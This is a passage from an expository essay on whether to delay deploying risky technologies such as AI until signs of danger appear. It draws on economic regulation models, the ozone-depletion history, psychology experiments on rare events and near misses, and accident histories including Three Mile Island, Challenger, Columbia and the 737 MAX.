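| It is dangerous, nothing appears, and it goes into use | 0.1 × (1 − q) | 10 − 300 = −290 |

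Multiplying each result by its probability and adding them up gives

9 − 29(1 − q) = 29q − 20

This is above zero only if q is greater than 20/29, or about 0.69. Even if the danger is certain to show itself, the delay is worth only 9. If the danger never shows itself, delaying and then deploying is worth −20, which is worse than deploying at once, because society has given up a period of benefits and then taken the same risk.

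When q is between about 0.34 and 0.69, holding back in the first period and then deploying is better than deploying at once but worse than never deploying. Deployment in the second period is worthwhile only if the chance of danger has fallen below 1 in 30, since 300/30 = 10. A quiet first period lowers it that far only when q is above 0.69. If q is lower, the government should keep holding back even after a quiet period.

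The required q also rises with the size of the possible loss, so waiting requires the most reliable signs for the dangers people most want to avoid. If the loss were 3,000 instead of 300, q would have to exceed 0.97.

The example leaves out a good deal:

- False alarms. If a safe technology sets off an alarm 20% of the time, and the alarm stops deployment, the required q rises from 0.69 to 0.75.
- Later benefits. If the technology yielded 10 in each of ten periods, deploying at once would be worth 70, and one period's delay would be worth 60 + 21q. Delay would then beat immediate deployment once q exceeded 0.48.
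- Reversible deployment. If a government could withdraw the technology before the second period, it could collect the early benefit of 10 and still wait for signs. Trying the technology would then be better than holding it back, whatever the value of q.

The example also treats q as fixed. In practice, q depends on how people learn, and economists who have modelled AI regulation disagree mainly about how that learning happens.

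### Information that comes with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, each sector already using the new technology may be unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

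Society does not know whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant rate λ, so each quiet year makes people more optimistic. After t quiet years, the odds of an eventual disaster fall to e^(−λt) times their initial value. If the initial probability is 10% and the rate is 5% a year, twenty quiet years reduce the probability to about 4%.

A sector should adopt the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it later. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should adopt it first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Adoption should usually start slowly and speed up later.

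A technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. Consider a sector where the new technology is 20% more productive than the old one, a disaster would cause damage worth twice the sector's output, and the chance of being unable to switch back is one half. Suppose also that the old technology improves by 1% a year, λ is 10% a year, and society discounts the future at 5%. If the new technology improves by 3% a year, then under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula the sector should adopt it once the probability of disaster is below 4.7%. If it improves by 4% a year, the probability has to be below 2.8%. Faster progress makes the eventual damage larger, while the output lost to a short delay is small compared with future output. Faster progress also widens the new technology's lead, which can favour adoption early on, but after some date the case for caution is stronger.

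In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, if that is impractical, keeping the technology out of the most sensitive sectors until the risk has fallen.

All of this assumes that danger becomes visible with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is reasonable for disinformation, which researchers can study on a small scale, but much less so for a danger that arises only when very capable systems are in wide use. The rate at which danger becomes visible also matters. If a real danger had a 5% chance of showing itself each year, a society would have to wait about 23 years to reach the 0.69 chance that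 the two-period example requires.

### Information that comes with use

Joshua Gans (2024) takes up the same question but assumes that people learn about a technology only if someone adopts it, according to Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024). Waiting then has little option value because no one learns anything new. Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) summarises Gans's result as showing that learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption. Gans also points to a drawback of leaving the rules uncertain. Patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible.

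Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also study learning by doing. According to Gan's summary, they find that taxes are not enough when developers disagree about the risk. This makes sense, since a tax high enough to restrain a cautious developer may have little effect on one who is sure the technology is safe.

These models assume that use reveals danger while there is still time to respond, and the two-period example shows how much depends on this. Suppose waiting reveals nothing, but a government can permanently deploy the technology at 5% of full scale, with 5% of the benefits and 5% of the possible harm. If this pilot has a chance q of revealing a real danger, it is worth 27.55q − 19.5, which is positive when q is above 0.71. The pilot is therefore worthwhile if the danger is likely to show at that scale. If the danger shows only near full scale, the pilot will look safe and the government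 will go on to deploy a dangerous technology.

### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both ways of learning. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society. The company is more eager than society to go ahead because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot tell what the company has learned.

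Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology in each period if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It then forbids the company to go further. The regulator recalculates the cap as it learns more, and the company is free to do as it likes below the cap.

They prove that no other rule has a better worst case across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences it might have. The main idea is that an eager company will stay below the cap only if it has a good reason, such as private bad news or a chance that bad news will arrive later. Society has even more reason to be careful in those cases, so it gains from the company's restraint. Of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never want to abandon halfway through.

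Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after a technology has both reached a large enough scale and been in use for long enough. But their theorem gives the form of the rule, not the level of the cap. If the regulator learns nothing from either time or use, the cap depends entirely on what the regulator believed at the start. The guarantee also requires the regulator to measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, and they don't say how to do either.

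Their 2024 paper explains why a hard quota on research can be safer than a tax when the possible harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology. While no disaster occurs, a developer becomes slightly more optimistic, just enough to continue, although a regulator with the same beliefs would prefer to stop. Under a simple tax on research, the developer can continue this way indefinitely, and there is no limit to how much society can lose. A hard quota stops the research whatever the developer believes.

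### A risk ceiling and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks instead whether a government can promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling while also limiting how far development falls behind. The limit on delay matters because a rival might overtake a developer that slows down too much. The main unknown is how much protection each month of safety research provides.

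Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and cover the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, the estimated chance of an irreversible loss of human control during this period is 75%. Many people would put it far lower, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10% for comparable outcomes. A lower figure would reduce the risk and the matching ceiling by the same proportion, so it would not change whether a government could keep both promises.

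Without any safety research, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus a 12-month delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline.

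A developer can come close to this limit by spending a year on safety research alone and then resuming development. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the developer can repeat its original path with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. This works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

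Whether to wait for signs depends partly on when a pause helps most. In Gan's basic scenario, a pause is most valuable at the start, because the early systems are fairly safe and the knowledge gained during the pause protects everything that follows. After about month 16, an ordinary pause would increase the danger, because the developer would spend it with a system that was already dangerous. A later pause can be better if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date. With both effects, the best time to start a year's pause is around month 9, but the gain over starting at once is only about 3 percentage points.

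Gan assumes that outside assessors can measure the risk, and that the regulator knows in advance how it will grow. Simply watching for a catastrophe would be a poor substitute for measurement, because three quarters of the danger in the scenario falls in the last three months. The chance of a catastrophe in the first twelve months is about 15%, which leaves an 85% chance of a year without one. After such a year, a person who began with even odds between this scenario and no danger at all should still give the scenario a 46% probability. By then, the original 18-month schedule would have only six months left.

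### Was the 2023 call for a pause premature?

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and executives signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* names Acemoglu among the signatories and notes that no discernible pause followed. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that, with hindsight, the call "seems premature" because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal.

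A lack of harm is weaker evidence that deployment was a good decision than it appears to be. In the two-period example, immediate deployment is a bad decision because it is worth −10 on average, yet nine times in ten it turns out well and yields 20. Someone who saw only the good result would wrongly conclude that the critics had been mistaken.

Like any record without a catastrophe, the harmless years since the letter count mainly against supporters who expected one soon. If a supporter put the chance of a catastrophe within three years at 5%, three harmless years favour the view that there was no risk by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05. The letter asked developers to build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". It did not predict a disaster by any date, and a harmless outcome does not show that anyone had good grounds for such confidence in 2023.

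Koh and Sanguanmoo's other reason is stronger. If much of what people now know about AI's dangers came from building and using larger models, a pause in 2023 would have postponed that knowledge along with the benefits. But a six-month pause would have postponed it by only about six months, and researchers could have spent that time studying GPT-4. To judge whether the delay would have been worthwhile, we would need to know what they would have found, and we can't infer that from the harmless outcome.

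"Premature" might also mean that a pause would be more useful later. Gan's basic scenario supports an early pause, but it starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering, far beyond anything that existed in 2023, so it does not show that the letter was right either. Koh and Sanguanmoo say only that "perhaps" the time for policy action is still some distance away.

### When new information misleads

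Learning can be slow, and new information can even move people's beliefs away from the truth. Some climate researchers call this negative learning. It tends to happen when people interpret good data with an incomplete model.

In the two-period example, suppose a government believes that a real danger has a 0.9 chance of becoming apparent in time, when the true chance is 0.5. It expects a delay to be worth 6.1, but the true value is −5.5. After a quiet period, the government thinks the probability of danger has fallen from 10% to about 1%, so it deploys the technology. The correct figure is about 5%, which is too high to justify deployment.

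Something similar happened with the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage it. A panel of the US National Research Council estimated in 1976 that ozone would eventually fall by 7.5%. Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion* that a new panel had raised the figure to 16.5% by early 1980. A British government report from the same time considered the significance of such estimates doubtful.

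The estimates then fell. In 1982, the US National Academy of Sciences suggested an ozone loss of 5 to 9% over a century if CFC use kept growing at its 1977 rate. By 1984, the projected loss was only 2 to 4% if emissions stayed at their 1980 level. These figures assume different emissions, so they are not directly comparable, but chemists had also revised their models toward smaller losses. Governments that preferred to wait could cite the latest science.

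In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by about 30% each October. According to Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole*, no study had predicted that the lower stratosphere there would be sensitive to chlorine. Scientists had been measuring reactions between gases more and more accurately, but those measurements could not reveal that their models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which turned out to be crucial over Antarctica.

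Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, and Michael Oppenheimer drew a general lesson from this history in *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008). They warn that scientific learning can mislead policymakers, particularly when researchers combine limited observations with simplified models of a complex system. Research on AI fits this description at least as well as research on the atmosphere does.

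Still, waiting eventually worked for ozone. Farman and his colleagues found the losses because they kept measuring ozone directly, in a place where the models predicted nothing unusual. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate in 2005 that the discovery did not fit the theoretical models and might have had natural causes. Governments nevertheless signed a strong treaty in Montreal in September 1987. They had enough time because the damage built up over years and the ozone layer could slowly recover once emissions stopped.

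## How people learn from rare events and near misses in experiments

The calculations so far assume that people draw the right conclusions from what they see. Psychologists test this by comparing two ways of learning about a risk. In a decision from description, people read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as on a leaflet that lists a drug's side effects. In a decision from experience, they see only a series of outcomes and have to work out the odds themselves, as people would if they relied on deployment to reveal the danger of AI.

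### Two unmarked buttons

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, asked 100 Israeli students to choose between pairs of options. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unmarked buttons, one for each option, and each click showed a random outcome from that option. They could click for free as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money, at 2 cents a point.

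| Choice | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Lose 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |
| Gain 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of gaining 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Gain 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of gaining 4 | 36% | 88% |

The first choice most resembles a rare catastrophe. The gamble loses slightly more on average than the alternative, 3.2 points against 3. Most students who read the odds avoided it, but almost three quarters of those who sampled took it. In all four choices, the samplers behaved as if the rare outcome mattered less than its probability warranted, which psychologists call underweighting. In the two gambles with an 80% chance of winning, the rare outcome is the 20% chance of getting nothing.

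The students who sampled typically clicked 15 times, or about seven times per button. Someone who clicks a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%. Of the 25 students who sampled the first choice, 12 saw the big loss less often than its odds implied. All 12 took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

Small samples lead more people to underestimate a rare risk than to overestimate it. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% risk, about 392 of them will see the bad outcome fewer than the expected two times, and 323 will see it more than twice. This imbalance grows as the outcome becomes rarer. With a 1% risk, about 820 of the 1,000 people would never see the bad outcome.

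More data do not fully solve the problem. In Barron and Erev (2003), *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, people chose between the buttons 400 times, and every choice affected their payoff. They took the gamble that risked a loss of 32 in 60% of rounds, so the average player must have suffered that loss about two dozen times.

One possible reason is that people rely mainly on recent outcomes, which usually don't include a rare event. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%. Blavatskyy's *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"* (2003) offers a simpler explanation, that people choose whichever option usually turns out better. For example, a 10% chance of losing 32 turns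 out better than a certain loss of 3 nine times in ten. This rule correctly predicts the majority's choice in all eight problems Blavatskyy examined, but not the size of the majority. If it is right, people will tend to favor any technology that usually beats the alternative, however bad its worst outcome is.

### How much do small samples explain?

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 decisions from experience. On average, choices based on descriptions and choices based on experience differed by 10 to 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky. When both were risky, it nearly vanished on one measure and shrank considerably on the other.

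People made a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. Wulff and colleagues conclude that small samples are the largest cause of the gap, but they are not the only one. The gap still averaged 14.8 points in studies that tried to remove sampling error, for instance by requiring 100 draws or by fixing the sequence to match the true odds.

The difference between 20 and 14.8 doesn't show that small samples explain a quarter of the gap, because the results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points and some of the methods changed the task in other ways. A cleaner test uses only cases in which people happened to see the outcomes in roughly the right proportions. Wulff and colleagues found 3,681 such cases, and the gap remained. Researchers disagree about what causes the remaining gap. When they estimate how much weight people give to the frequencies they saw, about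 as many analyses find that people give rare events too much weight as too little.

An incomplete sample made the decision look easier than it was. People whose sample missed a possible outcome chose the option with the better average in that sample 89% of the time, compared with 66% for people who had seen every outcome.

People who read a description of a rare outcome often give it too much weight, which helps to explain why they buy lottery tickets. Hertwig and colleagues use the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents who read this figure may worry about it more than they should. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure, and may hardly think about it. Here the doctor's experience leads to the better decision, so these experiments do not show that relying on warnings is always wiser than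 relying on experience.

### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

People can overestimate a danger and still act as if it were negligible. In Barron and Yechiam (2009), *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, 24 students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20. The average loss was the same for both options. During the second half, the students estimated the chance of the large loss at 27%, although they had seen it in only about 16% of rounds. Yet they took the gamble 80% of the time. Fifteen of the 24 showed both tendencies.

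Right after a large loss, students thought another one was less likely, but they became somewhat more cautious. Barron and Yechiam report the same pattern outside the laboratory, among people who had just lived through a suicide bombing. A survey in which officials or engineers say they take a risk seriously is therefore weak evidence about what they will do.

Even when people know the odds in advance, experience can lead them to accept the risk of a rare loss. When they choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the certain loss at first, but come to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback.

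### The hot stove effect

Experience can also make people too cautious. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on even a cold one. People stop trying things that turn out badly at first, so they never discover that the bad result was a fluke. They keep trying things that turn out well at first, so they find out whether the good result was a fluke.

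Suppose a company tries a new tool once, drops it for good if it fails, and otherwise uses it ten more times. A good tool that works 70% of the time will fail the first trial in 30% of cases, and the company will never learn of its mistake. A poor tool that works 30% of the time will pass the first trial just as often. But the chance that it then works in six or more of the next ten uses is under 5%, so the company will nearly always find out. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who merely use the disappointing option less often. They are slower to correct mistakes about that option because they collect less evidence about it.

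This is a good argument against permanently banning a technology after one early failure. A ban produces no evidence that could show it was unnecessary, but a small continuing trial or a pause with an end date can. The theory also says that people correct mistaken confidence, but this depends on failures being frequent. If a tool works well except for a disaster once in 1,000 uses, ten more uses have only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. People will then be too wary of technologies that fail early and often, and will put too much trust in those whose failures are rare but severe.

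### When an escape looks like a success

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University, have found that near misses often hinder people from learning about a danger, even though they reveal it without the full harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they argue that people in organisations count near misses as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, people judged the manager of a space mission about as favourably when only luck had saved the mission as when it went smoothly, and more favourably than when it failed, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three cases.

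In another experiment, students ran a simulated Mars rover day by day and decided when to risk damaging its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley gave all of them the same failure data, but gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group took more risks.

This can be a mistake. Suppose a system is equally likely to be fragile or sound. A fragile system has a close call in 30% of years, and half of its close calls end in disaster. A sound one has a close call in 10% of years, and a tenth of those end in disaster. The probability of a harmless close call in a year is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the fragile system and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the sound one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so an observer who sees a harmless close call should raise the probability that the system is fragile from 50% to about 63%. An observer who records only that the year passed without a disaster will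 lower it to about 46%.

A near miss is sometimes reassuring, however. If sound and unsound systems have close calls equally often and differ only in how often those close calls end in harm, a harmless ending is evidence that the system is sound. People therefore need to know whether a safeguard or luck prevented the accident.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied what shapes people's interpretation of near misses by asking them to imagine an approaching hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, or deep-water oil drilling. People took fewer precautions when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near miss resilient and the second vulnerable.

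How a near miss is described matters because it determines whether people picture the harm. In a hurricane experiment in Dillon and Tinsley (2015), *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, people who learned of an earlier near miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than people who learned nothing about the past. This drop did not occur when the account of the near miss included a vivid sign of harm. The harmless version made people more optimistic in general but did not change their tolerance for risk.

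Dillon thinks that near misses mainly change how bad people expect a disaster to be, and have less effect on how likely they think it is. If so, repeating the statistics will not help much. An incident report would do better to describe what would have happened if one more safeguard had failed. This can exaggerate the danger, since people can imagine almost any fault ending in disaster, so writers should also say how likely the worse outcome was.

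The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms have a similar effect. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the same coast soon afterwards. According to Dillon, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the needless evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. But in 2019, Florida residents worried less about flooding after Hurricane Dorian did not make landfall there, though some of that was relief that the storm had gone.

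### Warnings look clearer afterwards

Knowing that a disaster happened can make it seem more predictable than it was, so people who look back often conclude that someone should have seen it coming. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a chance of about one in three, while those he had told that the British won put it at more than half.

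Other groups heard a different outcome of the war, and they too judged that outcome more likely. Psychologists call this effect hindsight bias, and it persisted when researchers asked people to answer as if they did not know the result.

Hindsight bias makes it hard to judge warnings that came before a catastrophe. An engineer's memo looks decisive once the accident has happened, but the same office may have produced dozens of equally alarming memos about things that never went wrong. To judge the warning fairly, an investigator has to count those as well. The bias also favours people who ignored a warning and were lucky, because the harmless outcome then seems to have been obvious all along. The best protection is to write down beforehand how likely an event seems and which signs would change that estimate.

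### Students, experts and floods

One objection to these experiments is that most used small sums of money, and people would take more care with a catastrophe than a student might with 64 cents. Wulff and colleagues found no evidence that paying people for good choices changed the size of the gap. In one study they cite, people drew 33 times instead of 11 when payoffs were ten times as high, but a gap of 13 points remained. Even the higher payoffs were modest, so the objection has some force. Higher stakes make people sample for longer, but the extra sampling carries no penalty in a laboratory.

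Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies by Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin in which even professional risk experts, like the general public, became less careful after a near miss. But ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA recognised more of its near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance.

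The simplicity of the tasks is a more serious limitation. Olschewski and colleagues (2023) note in *The future of decisions from experience* that most experiments ask people to choose between two options using numbers. Real institutions have records, specialists and rules, which can preserve the memory of a rare event long after individuals have stopped thinking about it. The gap between decisions from description and decisions from experience also varies between experiments. In a more recent experiment that included four of the original choices, 48% of decisions from description were consistent with giving rare events too much weight, compared with 43% of decisions from experience. The difference was in the same direction as in the original experiment, but much smaller.

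Flood insurance shows how people respond to rare events when they face real losses. Justin Gallagher (2014) tracked insurance policies across the United States before and after large floods. In the year after a flood, the number of policies in the affected communities rose by about 9%. It then fell steadily, returning to its earlier level after about nine years, although the danger remained. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, the rise was about a third as large.

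Gallagher found that this pattern fits people who update their beliefs sensibly but forget older floods or never knew about them. Even a small rise can be reasonable after a dramatic flood, because one flood adds little information about the yearly risk if people already have a long local record. The decline is harder to defend, because a few dry years are weak evidence that floods have become rarer, and homeowners who cancel their policies are treating them as much stronger evidence.

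## Industrial accidents and the warnings before them

Organisations that run dangerous technology should be better than homeowners at learning from rare events. After a major accident, official investigators often reconstruct who saw what and when, and their reports are some of the best evidence on whether people learn from precursors.

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied 84 accident reports in the 1970s, and his *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) describes an incubation period, often lasting years, in which events accumulate that contradict accepted beliefs about a danger, but nobody understands what they mean. Each organisation has only part of the information, a more familiar problem takes up everyone's attention, officials dismiss complaints from outsiders, and people hesitate to fear the worst. In 1966, a heap of coal waste at Aberfan in Wales slid onto a school and nearby houses and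 killed 144 people. Heaps there had slid before, and local officials had written to the coal board about the danger to the school.

If Turner is right, waiting does produce signs of danger, but people fail to use them.

### The valve that stuck twice

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened, as it should. Mike Derivan, the supervisor on duty, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the valve stayed open after the pressure fell, so the reactor kept losing coolant.

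The operators relied on a gauge that measured the water level in one tank. That level rose even as the system lost water, because steam forming elsewhere pushed water into the tank. They mistakenly concluded that the system was too full and cut back the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they stopped the leak by closing a second valve. The reactor was not damaged, because it was running at only 9% of full power.

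Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American plants, both investigated. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make the same mistake again. A month later, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that if the reactor had been at full power, the water would quite possibly have fallen too low to cover the core. An engineer at another utility sent both organisations an analysis of the misleading water level. Neither organisation alerted the other plants.

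On 28 March 1979, 18 months after the Davis-Besse event, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with the reactor near full power. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. They cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and much of the core melted. The plant's structures held back almost all the radioactive iodine, so the accident was very expensive but not a catastrophe for the people nearby.

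The American sociologist Charles Perrow built *Normal Accidents* (1984) around this case. He argued that some systems are so complex that their parts can interact in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. Some systems are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. A system with both properties will occasionally have a serious accident however well people run it, and he called such accidents normal.

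Three Mile Island fits this description in many ways. Several small faults combined, over 100 alarms went off early on, and the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind. But the combination was foreseeable, because it had already occurred in Ohio, and a letter to operators might have prevented the accident. Perrow's defenders can reply that the next accident would have come from some other combination, which may be true but is very hard to test.

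### Rubber rings and foam

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them, the second as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the history of these seals:

- **1977.** A pressure test revealed that the joints opened slightly when the designers had expected them to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to the design, and in two memos, of January 1978 and January 1979, pressed for changes. The commission found no reply to either.
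- **November 1981.** On the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring that it was never supposed to touch. The review before the next flight did not consider it.
- **December 1982.** Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work, so that the failure of a single ring could destroy the shuttle. Three months later NASA waived its own rule requiring a backup.
- **Early 1984.** After further burns, the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed. NASA accepted this margin of about 5% and kept flying.
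- **January 1985.** In the coldest launch up to then, with the joints at 53°F (12°C), hot gas got past a main ring. Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable but is acceptable".
- **June 1985.** Engineers took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. Its main ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, and gas had begun to burn the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for each of the next six.
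- **31 July 1985.** The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to a vice president that the same failure in a joint between segments could cost human lives.
- **23 January 1986.** A tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error. It followed a request from Thiokol, and when the commission asked a Thiokol manager why he had sought closure with the problem unsolved, he answered: "Because I was asked to do it."
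- **28 January 1986.** Challenger launched with its joints at 31°F (−1°C). One of them failed, and seven astronauts died.

On the night before the launch, managers discussed whether cold made the rings less safe. They compared temperatures only among flights with damage in the joints between segments, and saw no pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. Thiokol also had a physical explanation from its own tests, in which a ring at 100°F kept contact with the metal as the gap widened, but a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

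The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see something the design did not allow for, analyse it, and decide to accept it. They then judge the next surprise against what they have already accepted. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that this can happen without rule-breaking or bad faith, because each step is small and follows the official procedure.

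The evidence for this view is strong. Mulloy agreed with a member of the commission that the limit for an acceptable burn had risen with experience. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, called the reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return became a reason to lower the standard. The astronaut Sally Ride argued that the nozzle joint's ring had lost far more material than the calculated maximum, so the calculation was wrong and engineers should have stopped trusting the similar one for the other joints.

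NASA made much the same mistake with the foam that insulated the shuttle's fuel tank. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but on the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat-protection tiles, and engineers had to replace more than 300. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) follows one source of large pieces, a block of foam near the front of the tank. A piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off in June 1983. Engineers repaired the tiles and closed the matter without correcting the cause. After the block lost foam again in 1992, one NASA office classed the damage as an "accepted flight risk" and another did not consider it a safety issue.

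On 7 October 2002, a 12-inch piece of foam came off the same block and is thought to have hit part of a booster. NASA's photo analysts wanted managers to record this as an anomaly, which would have required the agency to resolve it or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers had done so for every earlier loss from this block that they knew about, but this time they asked for a study instead and let its deadline slip until after Columbia's flight. Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam from the block struck its wing. The shuttle broke up while returning on 1 February, killing seven people.

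In the years between, further flights had added evidence but reduced concern. Vaughan points out that a long incubation period should help, because it gives people more time to intervene. The board included the normalisation of deviance in its explanation, but this is not independent support for the theory because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in which the board compared the two accidents.

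### A forecast of fifteen crashes

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. If one sensor failed, MCAS could do this repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew work out what to do, and they landed safely. Their entry in the maintenance log left out important details. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew and crashed after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

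On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive reminding pilots how to handle an unexpected nose-down movement. It did not mention MCAS (Aerospace America, 2019). By 3 December, FAA analysts had estimated that the fault, if not corrected, could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (AINonline, 2019) reports that the analysts assumed 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within 10 seconds.

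The 737 MAX was still in service on 10 March 2019, when one operated by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the model three days later. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reported that the agency said afterwards it had used the December analysis to confirm that its directive was the right step.

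This defence has some merit, because the agency expected Boeing to correct the software long before the fleet grew old. International Business Times gives the fleet a life of 45 years, over which 15 crashes would average one every three years. At that rate, the chance of a crash in the 97 days between the analysis and the Ethiopian accident was about 8.5%. The actual chance was lower, because the fleet was still far smaller than it would later become.

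But the estimate depended on the assumption about pilots. Investigators for the House Transportation Committee found that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Boeing had not told the FAA. If the true crash rate was ten times the estimate, the probability of a second crash within 97 days was about 59%. That is about 7 times its probability under the original estimate, so the Ethiopian crash was evidence for the higher rate.

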